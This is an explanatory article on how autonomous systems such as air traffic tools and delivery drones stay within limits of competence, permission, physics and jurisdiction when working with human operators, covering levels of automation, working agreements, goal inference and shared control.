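# How highly autonomous systems recognise and stay within bounds when working with human operators

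## What does it mean for an autonomous system to work within bounds?

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions to reach a goal. Many share a job with a human operator, who sets the goal, decides how much the machine may do alone and can step in to redirect it. A bound is a limit that the system must not cross on its own. In air traffic control, people had written down most of these bounds long before anyone thought of giving the work to a machine.

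In *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg imagine a future system that steers aircraft alongside a human controller. Two aircraft at the same altitude are going to pass too close to each other, and the system calculates that turning one slightly to the right is the most efficient remedy. That turn would bring the aircraft within 2.5 nautical miles (4.6 km) of the edge of the sector, the block of airspace this controller is responsible for. A human controller might call the controller of the neighbouring sector to ask whether that would be all right, but the system is neither authorised nor equipped to do so. Controllers routinely deal with trade-offs like this one.

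### Four kinds of bound

The system in the example is skilled enough to find the turn, and as far as it can tell the turn is safe, but it is still not allowed to go ahead.

Some bounds are limits of competence, beyond which a system no longer does its task well. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, lists ways an air traffic AI can fail. It may receive wrong information, mispredict a trajectory, or solve one conflict but create another. It may also lack information the controller has, such as the controller's own preferences. Nobody can draw this bound on a chart, because it shifts with the traffic, the weather and the quality of the data. A system may not detect that it has passed the bound, because it may lack the information that would expose its mistake.

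Permission is a separate bound, set when someone with authority decides what the system may do, whatever it is able to do. Pilots work under a strict bound of this kind. A clearance is a controller's authorisation for an aircraft to proceed under stated conditions, and according to the glossary of the US Federal Aviation Administration, the FAA (2026), a pilot may depart from it only in an emergency or after obtaining an amended one. A pilot who is capable of flying a better route may ask for it. An operator could similarly let a machine propose turns but not transmit them, and could relax that bound the next day.

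Some bounds are physical, and no operator can relax them. Two aircraft cannot be in the same place, and a small aircraft that meets the wake of a very large one may go out of control. Regulators set the working limit well short of the physical one to leave a margin of safety. The FAA's *Radar Separation* requires 5 miles between aircraft in most en-route airspace, and 8 miles for a small aircraft directly behind an Airbus A380 that is flying low and slowly. Two aircraft 4.9 miles apart where the 5-mile rule applies are breaking it, even though they are in no immediate danger of colliding.

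The last kind of bound is jurisdiction, which rules out the right turn. The airspace beyond the border belongs to another controller, so the system's own operator cannot approve the manoeuvre alone. Under the FAA rules, a controller who has not coordinated with the neighbour must keep aircraft 2½ miles from the boundary in most en-route airspace. This is half the required separation, so if both controllers follow the rule, aircraft on opposite sides of the border are at least 5 miles apart without either controller having to consult the other. The margin is 5 miles at around 60,000 feet and above, where aircraft need 10 miles between them, and also at lower levels if the neighbouring airspace does not use radar separation.

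Permission and jurisdiction are easy to confuse because the system has to ask in both cases. The operator's "yes" is enough if the operator set the limit, but if the limit protects a third party, it only means that the operator will ask someone else, and the system has to allow time for that. Bounds also overlap. In the example, the system lacks jurisdiction, but it may also lack the competence to judge the request, because the controller could know something about the neighbouring traffic that the system does not.

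### Automation, autonomy and authority

The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) defines automation broadly, as any device or system that does all or part of something a human operator used to do. A conflict alert, which warns a controller that two aircraft on the radar are getting too close, fits this definition. It follows a fixed procedure and does not choose between a turn and a climb. Autonomy is a narrower term for the ability to make such choices without outside input. Autonomous systems are therefore one kind of automation, and much of the rest has no autonomy.

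Autonomy is also a matter of degree. *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years* (2022) holds that no agent, human or machine, is fully autonomous, except perhaps in very limited contexts. It also proposes, as a claim for others to investigate, that a group of agents needs more coordination rules as its members become more autonomous. Air traffic control fits this claim fairly well, although people usually think of autonomy as freedom from rules. Controllers have wide discretion inside their sectors, and whole sections of their rulebook cover what happens at sector boundaries.

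Three further terms are easy to run together:

- Ability is the means and skill to do a task: to perceive the situation, choose a suitable action and carry it out, with whatever time and tools that requires.
- Authority is the right to take a given decision.
- Responsibility is the duty to see that something goes properly, and to answer for it afterwards.

In the opening example, the system can turn the aircraft right but does not have the authority to do so. The controller has the authority to approach the neighbour and is responsible for the result.

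A common design rule is that the three should nest. Nobody should be responsible for more than they have authority over, and no person or machine should have authority over more than it is able to handle:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

The first inequality is mostly about fairness and the second mostly about safety. Designers can break the rule without noticing. Suppose a machine makes decisions faster than its operator can follow, and the operator remains answerable for all of them. The operator still has full authority on paper but can no longer use it.

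Authority also includes the right to change who is in control. A machine may be authorised to steer but not to take over steering from a person. In one common arrangement, the operator can shift control in either direction, but the machine can only propose a shift.

### Levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale for dividing decisions between a person and a computer. Researchers still dispute how useful it is for design, but most of the field's vocabulary comes from it. The National Research Council used the following version.

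| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
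| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it so decides |
| 10 | Decides and does everything, ignoring the person |

If an operator is too busy to answer, the system does not act at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6, so the step between them is bigger than it looks. From level 7 upwards, the operator finds out only afterwards, if at all.

A system can operate at different levels for different actions. The system in the opening example might turn an aircraft away from the border at level 7 but need a person's approval, at level 5, to turn it towards the border. If the whole system were given a single level, an operator would therefore not learn much from it about the system's bounds.

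The National Research Council found another gap in the scale, which covers deciding and acting but not gathering and preparing information. Machines can do a lot of this work without deciding anything, so the Council added a separate scale for information, based on six things a machine might do with raw data. These include filtering out irrelevant items, combining the positions and speeds of two aircraft into a time to contact, and attaching an estimate of confidence to what it displays.

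The Council also argued for limiting the level of automation according to how uncertain and risky a decision's consequences are. In its examples from air traffic control, handing an aircraft to the next controller has predictable results and carries relatively little risk. Sending an instruction to an aircraft is less certain, since the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. The Council wanted the more uncertain tasks to stay at lower levels, which makes the scale a way to limit a machine as well as describe it.

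Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, took the separation further by splitting work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation, so a system has four levels rather than a single score. In air traffic control, automation contributes a good deal to the first two stages and almost nothing to the choice of action. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that current tools predict flight paths and point out possible conflicts but do not suggest what to do, and that no operational system automates the controller's decisions.

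Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes the work people do rather than only reducing it. A designer who raises the level of automation at one stage changes the operator's job too, perhaps without meaning to.

### Working as a team

Human-autonomy teaming is one response to that problem. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, describes it as a way to design hybrid teams, in which a human operator works with an artificial agent that can act independently in changing and uncertain situations. It differs from the older arrangement, supervisory control, in which the machine does the task while a person watches and takes over when it fails, a role people perform badly. The hard part of teaming, on Rauffet's account, is that the teammates are interdependent. Each does part of the work and needs something from the other. The controller in the opening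 example relies on the system to spot the conflict and work out the turns, and the system relies on the controller for access to the neighbour.

Researchers usually ask that a machine teammate be observable, predictable and directable. It is observable if other members of the team can see its state, what it knows and what it is about to do. It is predictable if they can anticipate its behaviour well enough to plan around it. It is directable if they can change its course, preferably by giving it a new goal or constraint rather than by taking over every movement.

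Operators' ability to observe, predict and direct a system all matter for keeping it within bounds. If operators cannot observe the system, they cannot tell when it is close to a limit. If they can observe it but not predict it, they have to keep watching and lose most of the benefit of delegating the work. If they can observe and predict it but not direct it, they can see a mistake but cannot correct it.

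The requirements can also conflict. A system that always turned the second of two converging aircraft would be very predictable but often wasteful. One that searched for the best solution every time would waste less, but its operator would find it harder to predict. Fixed bounds reduce this conflict somewhat, because an operator who cannot predict which solution the system will choose may still know which ones it will never choose without asking.

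### Air traffic control in brief

An air traffic control sector has a floor, a ceiling and sides. The FAA bases sectors on the main traffic flows, layers of altitude and controllers' workload, and one controller or a small group is responsible for each. Their first task is separation, which means keeping aircraft in the sector a minimum distance apart. In the basic course for new controllers at NATS, the British air traffic provider, that minimum is either 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically.

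Safe air traffic control requires more than maintaining the minimum separation between aircraft. Carvell and colleagues explain that trainee controllers learn to arrange traffic so that it will stay separated even if they issue no further instructions. For example, a controller might clear a climbing aircraft only to a level 1,000 feet below another aircraft crossing above it, and clear it higher later. If the radio failed before then, the two aircraft would still be separated. Each instruction thus includes a margin of safety in case the controller can't give another, and it would be good for autonomous systems to work the same way.

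When an aircraft flies from one sector to the next, the neighbouring controllers agree in advance on the point at which it will pass between them and its level when it does. The FAA's *Transfer of Radar Identification* sets out the steps for this transfer, called a handoff. The first controller must complete the handoff before the aircraft enters the next sector. Before accepting the aircraft, the receiving controller checks that the target on the screen is the right one and issues any restrictions needed for it to enter safely. Once the handoff begins, the first controller needs the receiver's spoken approval to change the aircraft's path, altitude or speed, unless the two have arranged otherwise. Authority over the aircraft therefore begins to move before it reaches the border, when it may still be well inside the first sector.

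If an aircraft will only briefly enter another controller's airspace, the first controller can use a point out, in which the other controller approves the entry but the first keeps talking to the pilot.

Controllers are this explicit partly because aircraft move so fast. An aircraft at 480 knots covers 5 nautical miles in under 40 seconds, and two of them head-on close that distance in about 19. Controllers would run out of time if they had to negotiate each case from scratch, so they need to know beforehand what the controller across the border will do, and they need words with only one meaning. A receiving controller who answers a handoff with "radar contact" confirms that the aircraft is identified and approves its entry.

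The other part is divided responsibility. Under the FAA's *Letters of Agreement (LOA)*, facilities use written agreements to delegate responsibility for control and settle jurisdiction at boundaries. Under an earlier edition, managers had to describe the delegated area, with a chart if they wished, and define the conditions for using it. Training is also specified in writing. Carvell and colleagues trace the British basic course from national regulation, through a document from the civil aviation regulator, to 39 objectives that an instructor can assess by watching someone control simulated traffic. Few other occupations give designers of autonomous systems so much written specification to work from.

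A machine can directly check limits on separation and jurisdiction, which are set as numbers and lines, but competence is a matter of an examiner's opinion of a person. The written rules are also not meant to cover everything. The FAA (2026) order on air traffic control, in its current form since 9 July 2026, prescribes procedures and phrases in great detail, yet the FAA's *Introduction* to the order also requires controllers to use their best judgement in situations that the order does not cover. That instruction relies on human controllers having years of training and a licence. A machine given the same instruction would first have to recognise that the order did not cover its situation.

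## How are limits and authority specified?

Outside air traffic control, designers of autonomous systems rarely have an existing set of rules to follow, so they have to decide which limits to write down and in what form. Researchers have proposed several ways of doing this, and a small invented example makes them easier to compare.

A drone is carrying blood samples from a clinic to a hospital 10 km away, at 1 km a minute. Its operator lets it change its route without asking, as long as it reports each change. An area north of the route is closed to drones because a police helicopter is working there, above a warehouse fire. Halfway through the flight, a thunderstorm builds up across the drone's path. A detour to the north adds 1 km but goes through the closed area. A detour to the south adds 4 km, and the battery has enough charge for it.

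### Four sets of actions

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two ways people use the word autonomy. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. The drone is self-sufficient enough to fly through the closed zone, but it is not free to do so.

Jeffrey Bradshaw and other co-authors had earlier worked this distinction into a more detailed account, which they called adjustable autonomy. It sorts actions into overlapping sets:

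- Possible actions are those that someone could carry out in the present situation, alone or with help. Getting the zone reopened is possible, because the operator could telephone the fire commander.
- Independently achievable actions are those the drone can carry out without help. Both detours belong here, but reopening the zone does not.
- Permitted actions are those that someone with the authority to decide has allowed. The southern detour is permitted and the northern one is not.
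- Obligated actions are those the drone must carry out, such as reporting a change of route.

What the drone is free to do by itself is the overlap of two of these sets:

free to do alone = independently achievable ∩ permitted

Each set can grow or shrink separately. If the hospital closes its landing pad, no one can deliver there. If ice forms on the propellers, this drone could not fly the southern detour, though another aircraft might. A better weather sensor would let the drone achieve more alone, perhaps by finding a way between storm cells. The operator can widen or narrow the permissions with a single message, and can add or waive an obligation just as quickly. Permissions are therefore the easiest set to adjust, but adjusting them doesn't change what the drone is able to do, so a drone without permission to enter the zone could still fly into it by mistake.

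Trouble comes from the places where the sets fail to line up.

| Mismatch | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Achievable but not permitted | The drone could fly the southern detour safely, but the operator has forbidden all rerouting | Delay, and more work for the operator |
| Permitted but not achievable | Nobody has forbidden the drone to fly on through the storm, which would bring it down | A likely accident |
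| Obligated but not achievable | The drone must report changes of route, but its radio has failed | The operator takes silence to mean that nothing has changed |
| Obligated but not permitted | The samples must arrive within 12 minutes, and only the route through the zone is fast enough | The drone must break one rule, and perhaps nobody has said which |

Bradshaw and colleagues call the first of these mismatches under-reliance and the second over-trust. Their example of under-reliance is NASA's early Mars rovers. The rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them, but a failure would have been so costly that a sizeable team of engineers managed them in detail. Some mismatches of this kind are deliberate, such as the closed zone, which is meant to forbid something that drones can do.

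Over-trust is usually more dangerous than under-reliance because it leads to accidents rather than delays. But delays can be dangerous too, as when a drone that isn't allowed to reroute on its own might drain its battery hovering in front of a storm while it waits for an operator to answer.

Even when the two sets match, a machine that is both very capable and very free still has to be observable. The drone's obligation to report helps with that, because the operator learns that the samples will be four minutes late and the drone loses no freedom.

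### Keeping authority in step with ability

Sets of actions describe a situation at one moment, but ability can change during a flight while permissions stay the same. The rule that responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability, is most useful when this happens.

Suppose the drone may fly as close as 100 metres to the edge of the closed zone. The operator agreed to this distance because satellite positioning is normally accurate to about 10 metres. Near some tall buildings the error grows to 200 metres. The drone still has the same authority, but its positioning is no longer accurate enough to justify it. It could be 100 metres inside the zone while its log shows it 100 metres outside, so checking the logged position against the specification would not reveal a breach.

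One fix is to make the drone's permission depend on how accurately it can determine its position. When positioning is poor, the required distance could grow to 300 metres, or the drone could lose permission to reroute near the zone. Either option works only if the drone can estimate its own error reasonably well.

The same failure affects who is responsible. If the operator's display shows the drone as a dot with no sign of the error, the operator cannot notice the problem and should not be held responsible for it. Commonly, the people behind the machine are responsible for making it behave as technical standards describe, and the operator is responsible for using it as the manual describes. Under that division, the manufacturer is responsible for a display that hides the error. Designers settle most of these matters before take-off, or investigators and courts settle them after an accident.

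A fuller version of the rule adds control, which means actually influencing what happens. Ability makes control possible and authority makes it legitimate, but someone still has to exercise it. The operator and the machine can each hold a share of control, from fully manual to fully automatic, and the shares should add up to the whole. They may not if the two have different records of who is in charge. For example, an operator might press a button to take over a drone, see it still flying smoothly, and let go of the controls, believing the automation is steering. If the automation has already withdrawn, nobody is steering, and there is a deficit of control. There is a surplus when the operator steers one way and the automation steers another. In cars, a surplus mostly annoys drivers, while a deficit can cause a crash.

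Designers sometimes deliberately break the rule that authority should match ability. HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated vehicles, let the automation take over when an emergency left the driver too little time to react. The driver kept the authority to take control back, although by then the driver's ability to use it well had fallen sharply. The designers accepted this mismatch because the law required that a driver could always override the automation.

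Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, also connect control, ability, authority and responsibility to autonomy and accountability. With any number of terms, the rule is a test of consistency, so it can expose a bad arrangement but doesn't show which of several consistent ones is best. For example, an arrangement is consistent if the operator forbids the drone to do anything on its own, takes responsibility for everything, and is able to fly it.

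### The level at which a system makes decisions

Neither account gives much detail about the kind of thinking a machine does within its limits. Lundberg and Johansson (2020) address this in *A framework for describing interaction* with the Joint Control Framework, a method for describing how people and machines control something together. An analyst first maps the processes and who controls them, then identifies the level at which each decision is made, and finally plots the exchanges over time.

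The levels of autonomy in cognitive control (LACC) run from physical action up to an understanding of the situation. The bottom two concern how something happens, the middle two what the system does, and the top two why.

| Level | What it covers | In the drone's case |
|---|---|---|
| 6 Framing | What kind of situation this is | An emergency is under way near the route |
| 5 Effects | The overall goal | Get usable samples to the hospital |
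| 4 Values | Priorities and trade-offs | Weigh delay against battery reserve |
| 3 Generic | The type of plan | Go round an obstacle |
| 2 Implementations | The plan fitted to this place and time | Turn south at the canal, rejoin the route at the bridge |
| 1 Physical | Objects and movements | Positions, speeds, the turn itself |

An operator can intervene at any level. At level 1 the operator might give the drone a different heading, at level 4 tell it to save battery even if the samples arrive late, and at level 6 tell it that this is an emergency delivery.

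Two systems can have the same level of automation and still make decisions at very different levels of this table. For example, two drones might both reroute themselves and then inform the operator, which is level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. One picks from three detours that an engineer stored before the flight, so someone can check all three against the map of closed zones before take-off. The other generates its own detours by weighing delay, battery and noise. Nobody can list all the routes it might generate, so its limits have to be constraints that hold for any route. Someone also has to check its priorities, because a drone that puts too much weight on avoiding delay will fly as close to a closed zone as the rules allow.

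The framework marks three kinds of event: perception points, where someone receives information about the process; decision points, where they decide what to do; and action points, where they can affect the process. The framework's notation, the Score, has six parallel lines, one for each level, with time running from left to right. The analyst places the points on these lines. An action's level depends on what the control represents, so moving a physical lever is an action at level 4 if the lever sets the balance between two goals.

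Lundberg and Johansson plotted a landing clearance from a simulated control tower. The controller checks the aircraft's position on the radar display, a perception at level 1, and recognises that it is ready to land, a decision at level 6. The controller then reads the wind, decides at level 3 whether it suits the planned landing, and reports it to the pilot. Next, the controller scans the runway visually, which involves several more perceptions at level 1, then judges that the aircraft can land and clears it to do so. All the information arrives at the lowest level, so the controller has to work out what it means.

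The other episode comes from a prototype for managing heavy drone traffic over a city. The operator sees congestion or noise on a heat map, which is level 4 information, and sets a limit on it at the same level. The automation then lets fewer drones fly. If the operator instead approves or refuses drones one at a time, the work drops to level 1, and the operator has to guess how each refusal will affect congestion.

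In the episode with little automation, the operator has to work upwards from objects to their meaning, while in the highly automated one, the screen shows the meaning and the operator has to work downwards to find the information it is based on. The operator of the blood drone would have this second difficulty. A report that the samples will be four minutes late is information at level 4, but the operator needs the new route itself, at level 2, to see whether it avoids the closed zone.

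The framework describes limits but does not enforce them, and the evidence for it is thin. When Lundberg and Johansson published it, they had not yet applied it through a complete design cycle or measured how much effort it takes compared with other methods. Its levels draw on models that researchers had used for decades, which is some reason to think they are sensible.

### Agreeing terms in advance

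A working agreement turns such an analysis into terms that both sides can use. It sets in advance which tasks the person and the machine each do, under what conditions, and when the division changes. The letters of agreement between air traffic facilities are an obvious model from human practice. IMPACT, a US military research project, used working agreements to let a few people control several teams of uncrewed vehicles. Its software assigned tasks to people or to automated assistants, and users specified in an agreement how much authority the software had to do so.

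An agreement for the blood drone could replace the operator's general permission with something like this:

- If a detour adds 3 km or less and stays at least 100 metres outside the closed zone, the drone takes it and reports afterwards.
- If a detour adds more than 3 km, the drone proposes it and goes ahead after 20 seconds unless the operator objects.
- If the drone's position error exceeds 50 metres, it stays at least 300 metres from the zone.
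- The drone enters the zone only if the operator has asked the fire commander and the commander has agreed.
- If no route meets these terms, the drone lands at the nearest of three agreed sites.
- The operator can take over at any time, which suspends the agreement until the operator hands control back.

The southern detour adds 4 km, so the operator has 20 seconds to object. Much of the agreement's value comes from the operator knowing this before the storm appeared, because it is easier to decide what silence should mean at a desk than while the battery runs down. The agreement also lets the decision draw on both the drone's measurements of the storm and battery and what the operator may know, such as that the hospital can wait.

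Every extra condition makes the agreement fit more situations but gives the operator more to remember, and an operator who misremembers the terms will predict the drone's behaviour wrongly. Under the final term, people may be more willing to rely on a machine that they can always override, but they may also override it when it is right.

There is little direct evidence that working agreements improve results. A university thesis, *Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management*, tested them in a simulation in which a first responder, a team leader and an AI agent divided the work. The results suggest that agreements that tailored the agent's notifications and behaviour to the user made the team better at decisions involving competing values. But the study had only 24 participants, and 11 of them were specialists in human-agent teaming, the field that produced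 the idea. The other 13 were professional firefighters.

### The dispute over levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank's scale is older than any of these accounts, and researchers disagree about whether it still has a use.

Bradshaw and colleagues argue against using levels of autonomy as a basis for planning new systems. They cite a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. After hearing from several organisations that used levels, the task force recommended that the department abandon the debate over how to define them. One reason was that a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and a single level cannot describe them all.

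They also object that it is not always clear which of two actions is higher on the scale, and that a single ranking cannot represent a machine that is low in self-sufficiency and high in self-directedness. In their view, levels also encourage the belief that automation simply replaces human work, which Parasuraman and colleagues had already warned against. Their last objection is that levels describe how to divide work, while many of the difficult problems are about doing it together.

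Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) objected on more empirical grounds. They argued that if levels of automation were a good basis for design, a system's level should help predict its operators' workload, performance and awareness of the situation. It has not done so in complex workplaces. They saw no point in finer scales and wanted researchers to look for a different approach.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman also objects to the scale's assumption that more automation means less human control. He thinks a design can increase both. In the city drone prototype, for example, an operator who can cap congestion with one setting has more automation and arguably more control than one who must approve every flight.

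Kaber (2018) defended levels of automation, which describe who does what, and argued that critics often confuse them with levels of autonomy, which describe how independent a machine is. Kaber also argued that engineers need to know who does what in which situation to build any design, however cooperative, and that levels are a convenient way to tell them.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) supports the defenders against the charge that research on levels ignored teamwork. It reviews a set of experiments in which researchers systematically varied the roles of person and machine, and it counts these as genuine studies of teams because person and machine depended on each other to reach a common goal. The experiments do much less to answer Jamieson and Skraaning, whose doubt was about complex workplaces, because the tasks were simulated.

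The critics are right that a level is a poor summary of a whole system. A drone that may enter the closed zone and one that may not can both be at level 7, because the scale doesn't include the limit that matters most here. But Kaber is right about what engineers need, because levels work well for describing single terms of an agreement. The drone's working agreement puts short detours at level 7 and long ones at level 6, a distinction that someone programming the drone would ask about.

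In practice, designers seem to be settling on a similar approach. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) studied an uncrewed naval vessel and combined levels of autonomy with team design patterns, which are reusable descriptions of how people and machines share work. One of their patterns mixes several levels. Levels have also spread to software agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes five, defined by the user's role, from operating the agent to observing it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's edition of the essay describes autonomy as a design decision that can be made separately from the agent's capability. Bradshaw makes a similar distinction between self-directedness and self-sufficiency.

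### Limits nobody wrote down

Suppose an air ambulance starts landing on a playing field south of the fire while the drone is in the air. Nobody has closed the airspace above the field yet, and the southern detour passes low over it.

The drone is able and permitted to fly the detour. Its positioning is accurate, so its authority matches its ability. It has proposed the route, as the agreement requires, and the operator, whose screen shows a line and an arrival time, has not objected. Although the drone has followed every rule, it is about to fly into the path of a helicopter.

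A stricter default might help, but forbidding everything the designers have not considered makes a machine less useful as well as less surprising. If the drone could fly only along approved corridors, the playing field might be off limits, but so might the southern detour, and the drone would then land without delivering the samples.

Bradshaw and colleagues use a thermostat to illustrate the general problem. It seems autonomous in a house, but it was not designed to work outdoors in Antarctica. Every machine is designed with assumptions about where it will work, and software can do very well while those assumptions hold but fail badly once the situation changes. Trouble often comes from assumptions that nobody realised they were making.

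In the Joint Control Framework, the missing limit belongs at the level of framing. Someone who understood the situation as a rescue operation, and not just as a polygon on a map, would expect more helicopters. The framework gives the analyst a place to record that understanding but doesn't supply it. The drone has only the coordinates of the zone, whereas a human pilot who had heard about the fire might well keep away from the playing field too, because the reason for closing the zone also applies there.

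## How does the system work out what the operator wants?

To understand the purpose of a limit, such as a closed flight zone, a machine needs some idea of what people want. It can infer this from what they do, or they can tell it. Inference requires no effort from the operator, but the machine may guess wrong without anyone noticing. Instructions take time to give, and they work only if the machine interprets the words as the operator meant them. Most practical systems use both.

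### Inferring a goal from actions

Suppose the operator of the blood drone takes over the steering as it reaches the town and doesn't explain why. The samples might be going to the hospital in the west or to a laboratory in the east. If the operator turns west, the hospital becomes the more likely destination, and the system can use inverse planning to calculate how much more likely. Inverse planning works backwards from the operator's actions to the goal that would make them a sensible choice, whereas ordinary planning starts with a goal and looks for efficient ways to reach it.

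*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023), which is about animating characters so that viewers can tell what they want, gives the rule in its usual form:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(goal) × P(action | goal)

P(goal) is the prior, or how likely the goal seemed before the operator did anything. P(action | goal) is how likely the operator would be to take this action if they had that goal. The system multiplies the two for each goal, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

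The second factor requires a model of the operator. The usual assumption is that people tend to choose cheap routes to their goals but don't always manage it. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), it takes this form:

P(action | goal) = e^(−β × cost of this action) ÷ the sum of e^(−β × cost) over all available actions

An action's cost is the estimated cost of the best plan that includes it, such as the plan's total flying time. Each extra unit of cost makes an action less likely by the same factor. The parameter β measures how rational the operator is. At β = 0 the operator acts at random, and at a high β the operator almost always takes the action with the lowest cost.

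For the drone, suppose that both destinations are equally likely at first, a turn the wrong way adds 2 minutes, and β is 1.

| | Hospital | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Extra cost of turning west | 0 | 2 |
| Extra cost of turning east | 2 | 0 |
| Probability of turning west | 1 ÷ (1 + 0.135) = 0.88 | 0.135 ÷ (1 + 0.135) = 0.12 |
| Probability of the goal after one turn west | 0.88 | 0.12 |
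| Probability of the goal after two | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The system uses the probabilities after the first turn as its priors for the second, which here has the same costs. Two small movements are therefore enough to make it almost certain.

Real operators have many possible goals, and exact inference requires simulating a plan for each. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) reduces this work by using recent events to propose a few goals and testing only those. For example, when someone is spelling a word with lettered blocks, an "i" on top of an "n" is enough for the method to propose "pink".

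### When the model of the operator is wrong

The 98% figure is accurate only if the model of the operator is. Suppose the operator is using a stiff joystick in gusty wind, so the true β is 0.1. The operator is then almost equally likely to turn west or east, whatever the destination, and after two turns west the system should give the hospital a probability of only 60%. If it still assumes a β of 1, it will give the hospital 98%.

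The system's costs can also be wrong. For example, the operator may see a crane that is missing from the drone's map and have to go west around it to reach either destination. The turns are then no evidence of which destination the operator wants, so the correct probability is still 50%. The system again calculates 98%, and a third turn raises this above 99%. More turns make the error worse because the system misinterprets each one in the same way.

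The operator's goal may also be missing from the system's list. If the operator is heading for an emergency landing site in the west, the system can only divide probability between the hospital and the laboratory, and it will settle on the hospital. A rule such as "act without asking above 95% confidence" would not help in any of these cases.

Researchers have built more realistic models of people. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a person plans a little way ahead, acts, and then plans again. Its method can infer a goal even from attempts that fail or double back, and was more accurate than methods based on simpler ideas of rationality. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) separates mistakes about the goal, the plan and the action. The distinction matters because an operator who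 has confused two hospitals needs different help from one whose hand slipped.

Better models of human error would help with the joystick, but not with the crane, where the operator has made no error.

### The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate

The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a five-year, $80 million programme in the 1990s, was one of the largest attempts to infer operators' intentions in real time. It developed an assistant for the two-person crews of attack and scout helicopters. Miller and Dorneich (2006), in *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*, trace the idea to a 1980s US Air Force programme for fighter pilots. Its designers chose the word "associate" for a machine that could take some initiative but would always serve the crew's goals.

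*User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller and Hannen, 1999) describes the associate's method, which was simpler than inverse planning. Before take-off, the mission plan was represented as a network of tasks, each with conditions for when it began and ended. In flight, a component called the Crew Intent Estimator compared the pilots' actions with the plan and with templates of other things crews do. For example, the sensors could not detect small-arms fire, but if the pilot started to swerve, swing a weapon round and use the radio, the estimator could infer that the crew had met an unexpected threat.

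The cockpit displays would then change to suit the new task, with the map showing threat symbols instead of navigation symbols and zooming in on the relevant area. The design also let the associate reassign work, but only among arrangements the pilots had approved beforehand. For example, they might let it send a report on the threat by itself, or only with the copilot's approval. The associate could therefore use what it inferred about the crew's intent to choose among permitted arrangements, but not to gain new permissions.

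Crews could see and correct what the associate inferred. Four small buttons on each pilot's instrument panel showed the inferred mission phase and the inferred main tasks of the pilot, the copilot and the associate. A pilot who disagreed could press a button and enter a different task. According to Miller and Dorneich, a pilot could also tell the associate, in effect, that the crew did not intend to attack and that it should stop trying to help them attack.

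In early 1998, four crews tested the associate in a Boeing simulator. They flew some missions with it and others with only the same advanced sensors and equipment. For these tests, the intent estimator covered a single task, the response to an unexpected threat. The eight pilots gave their opinions on five-point scales:

- They rated how often the associate recognised the task when it should have at 4.15, or roughly "frequently".
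- They rated how often it responded to a threat that they meant to fly past at 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then".
- They gave the four buttons between 4.0 and 4.4 for usefulness.

They also reported a lower workload with the associate, at 46 points against 57. They could switch off its display features at any time, but none did.

These results are encouraging for an estimator that was sometimes wrong, but they are based on eight people's impressions. The drop in workload came from the whole associate, so it is hard to say how much the intent estimator contributed. Miller and Hannen also wanted the associate to get better at distinguishing a response to a threat from a deliberate attack, which presumably involves many of the same movements.

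Flight tests followed in a modified Apache helicopter at the Army's Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Boeing (1999) counted more than 91 successful sorties, which shows that the associate could work in a real aircraft, but not how often it was right about what its crew intended.

Two years later, Funk and Miller argued in *User Acceptance and Plan Recognition* that even perfect inference might not be enough. They imagine a driver telling a passenger that they need milk. The car's navigation system then says to turn right, and the driver can't tell whether it overheard and chose a route past the shop or is still following the old route. In their view, a machine can adapt to a situation only if the operator does more work to direct it or accepts less predictable behaviour from it. They thought the Air Force's earlier associate had been too autonomous.

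The designers of the Army's associate had noticed that pilots in two-seat cockpits spend up to a third of their time discussing their plans and intentions. If two trained people need to talk that much, it seems optimistic to expect a machine to work out what a pilot intends just by watching. Funk and Miller suggest that the four buttons may be why pilots tolerated the associate's mistakes. That is plausible, but the simulator tests did not compare the associate with and without the buttons.

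### Sharing the controls

In the helicopter, a wrong inference mostly affected what was on a screen, but in shared control, where a person and a machine steer at the same time, it affects the movement.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy-Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, showed that one formula covers many such systems:

command = (1 − α) × the person's input + α × the machine's input

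In one study, a person steers a robot arm towards an object. The robot predicts which object the person wants and works out its own way of reaching it. A parameter, α, sets how much the robot's motion counts. The researchers varied how strongly the robot helped, how hard the task was and whether the prediction was right. They concluded that no single value of α suits every case, and that α should depend on the robot's confidence and on who is steering.

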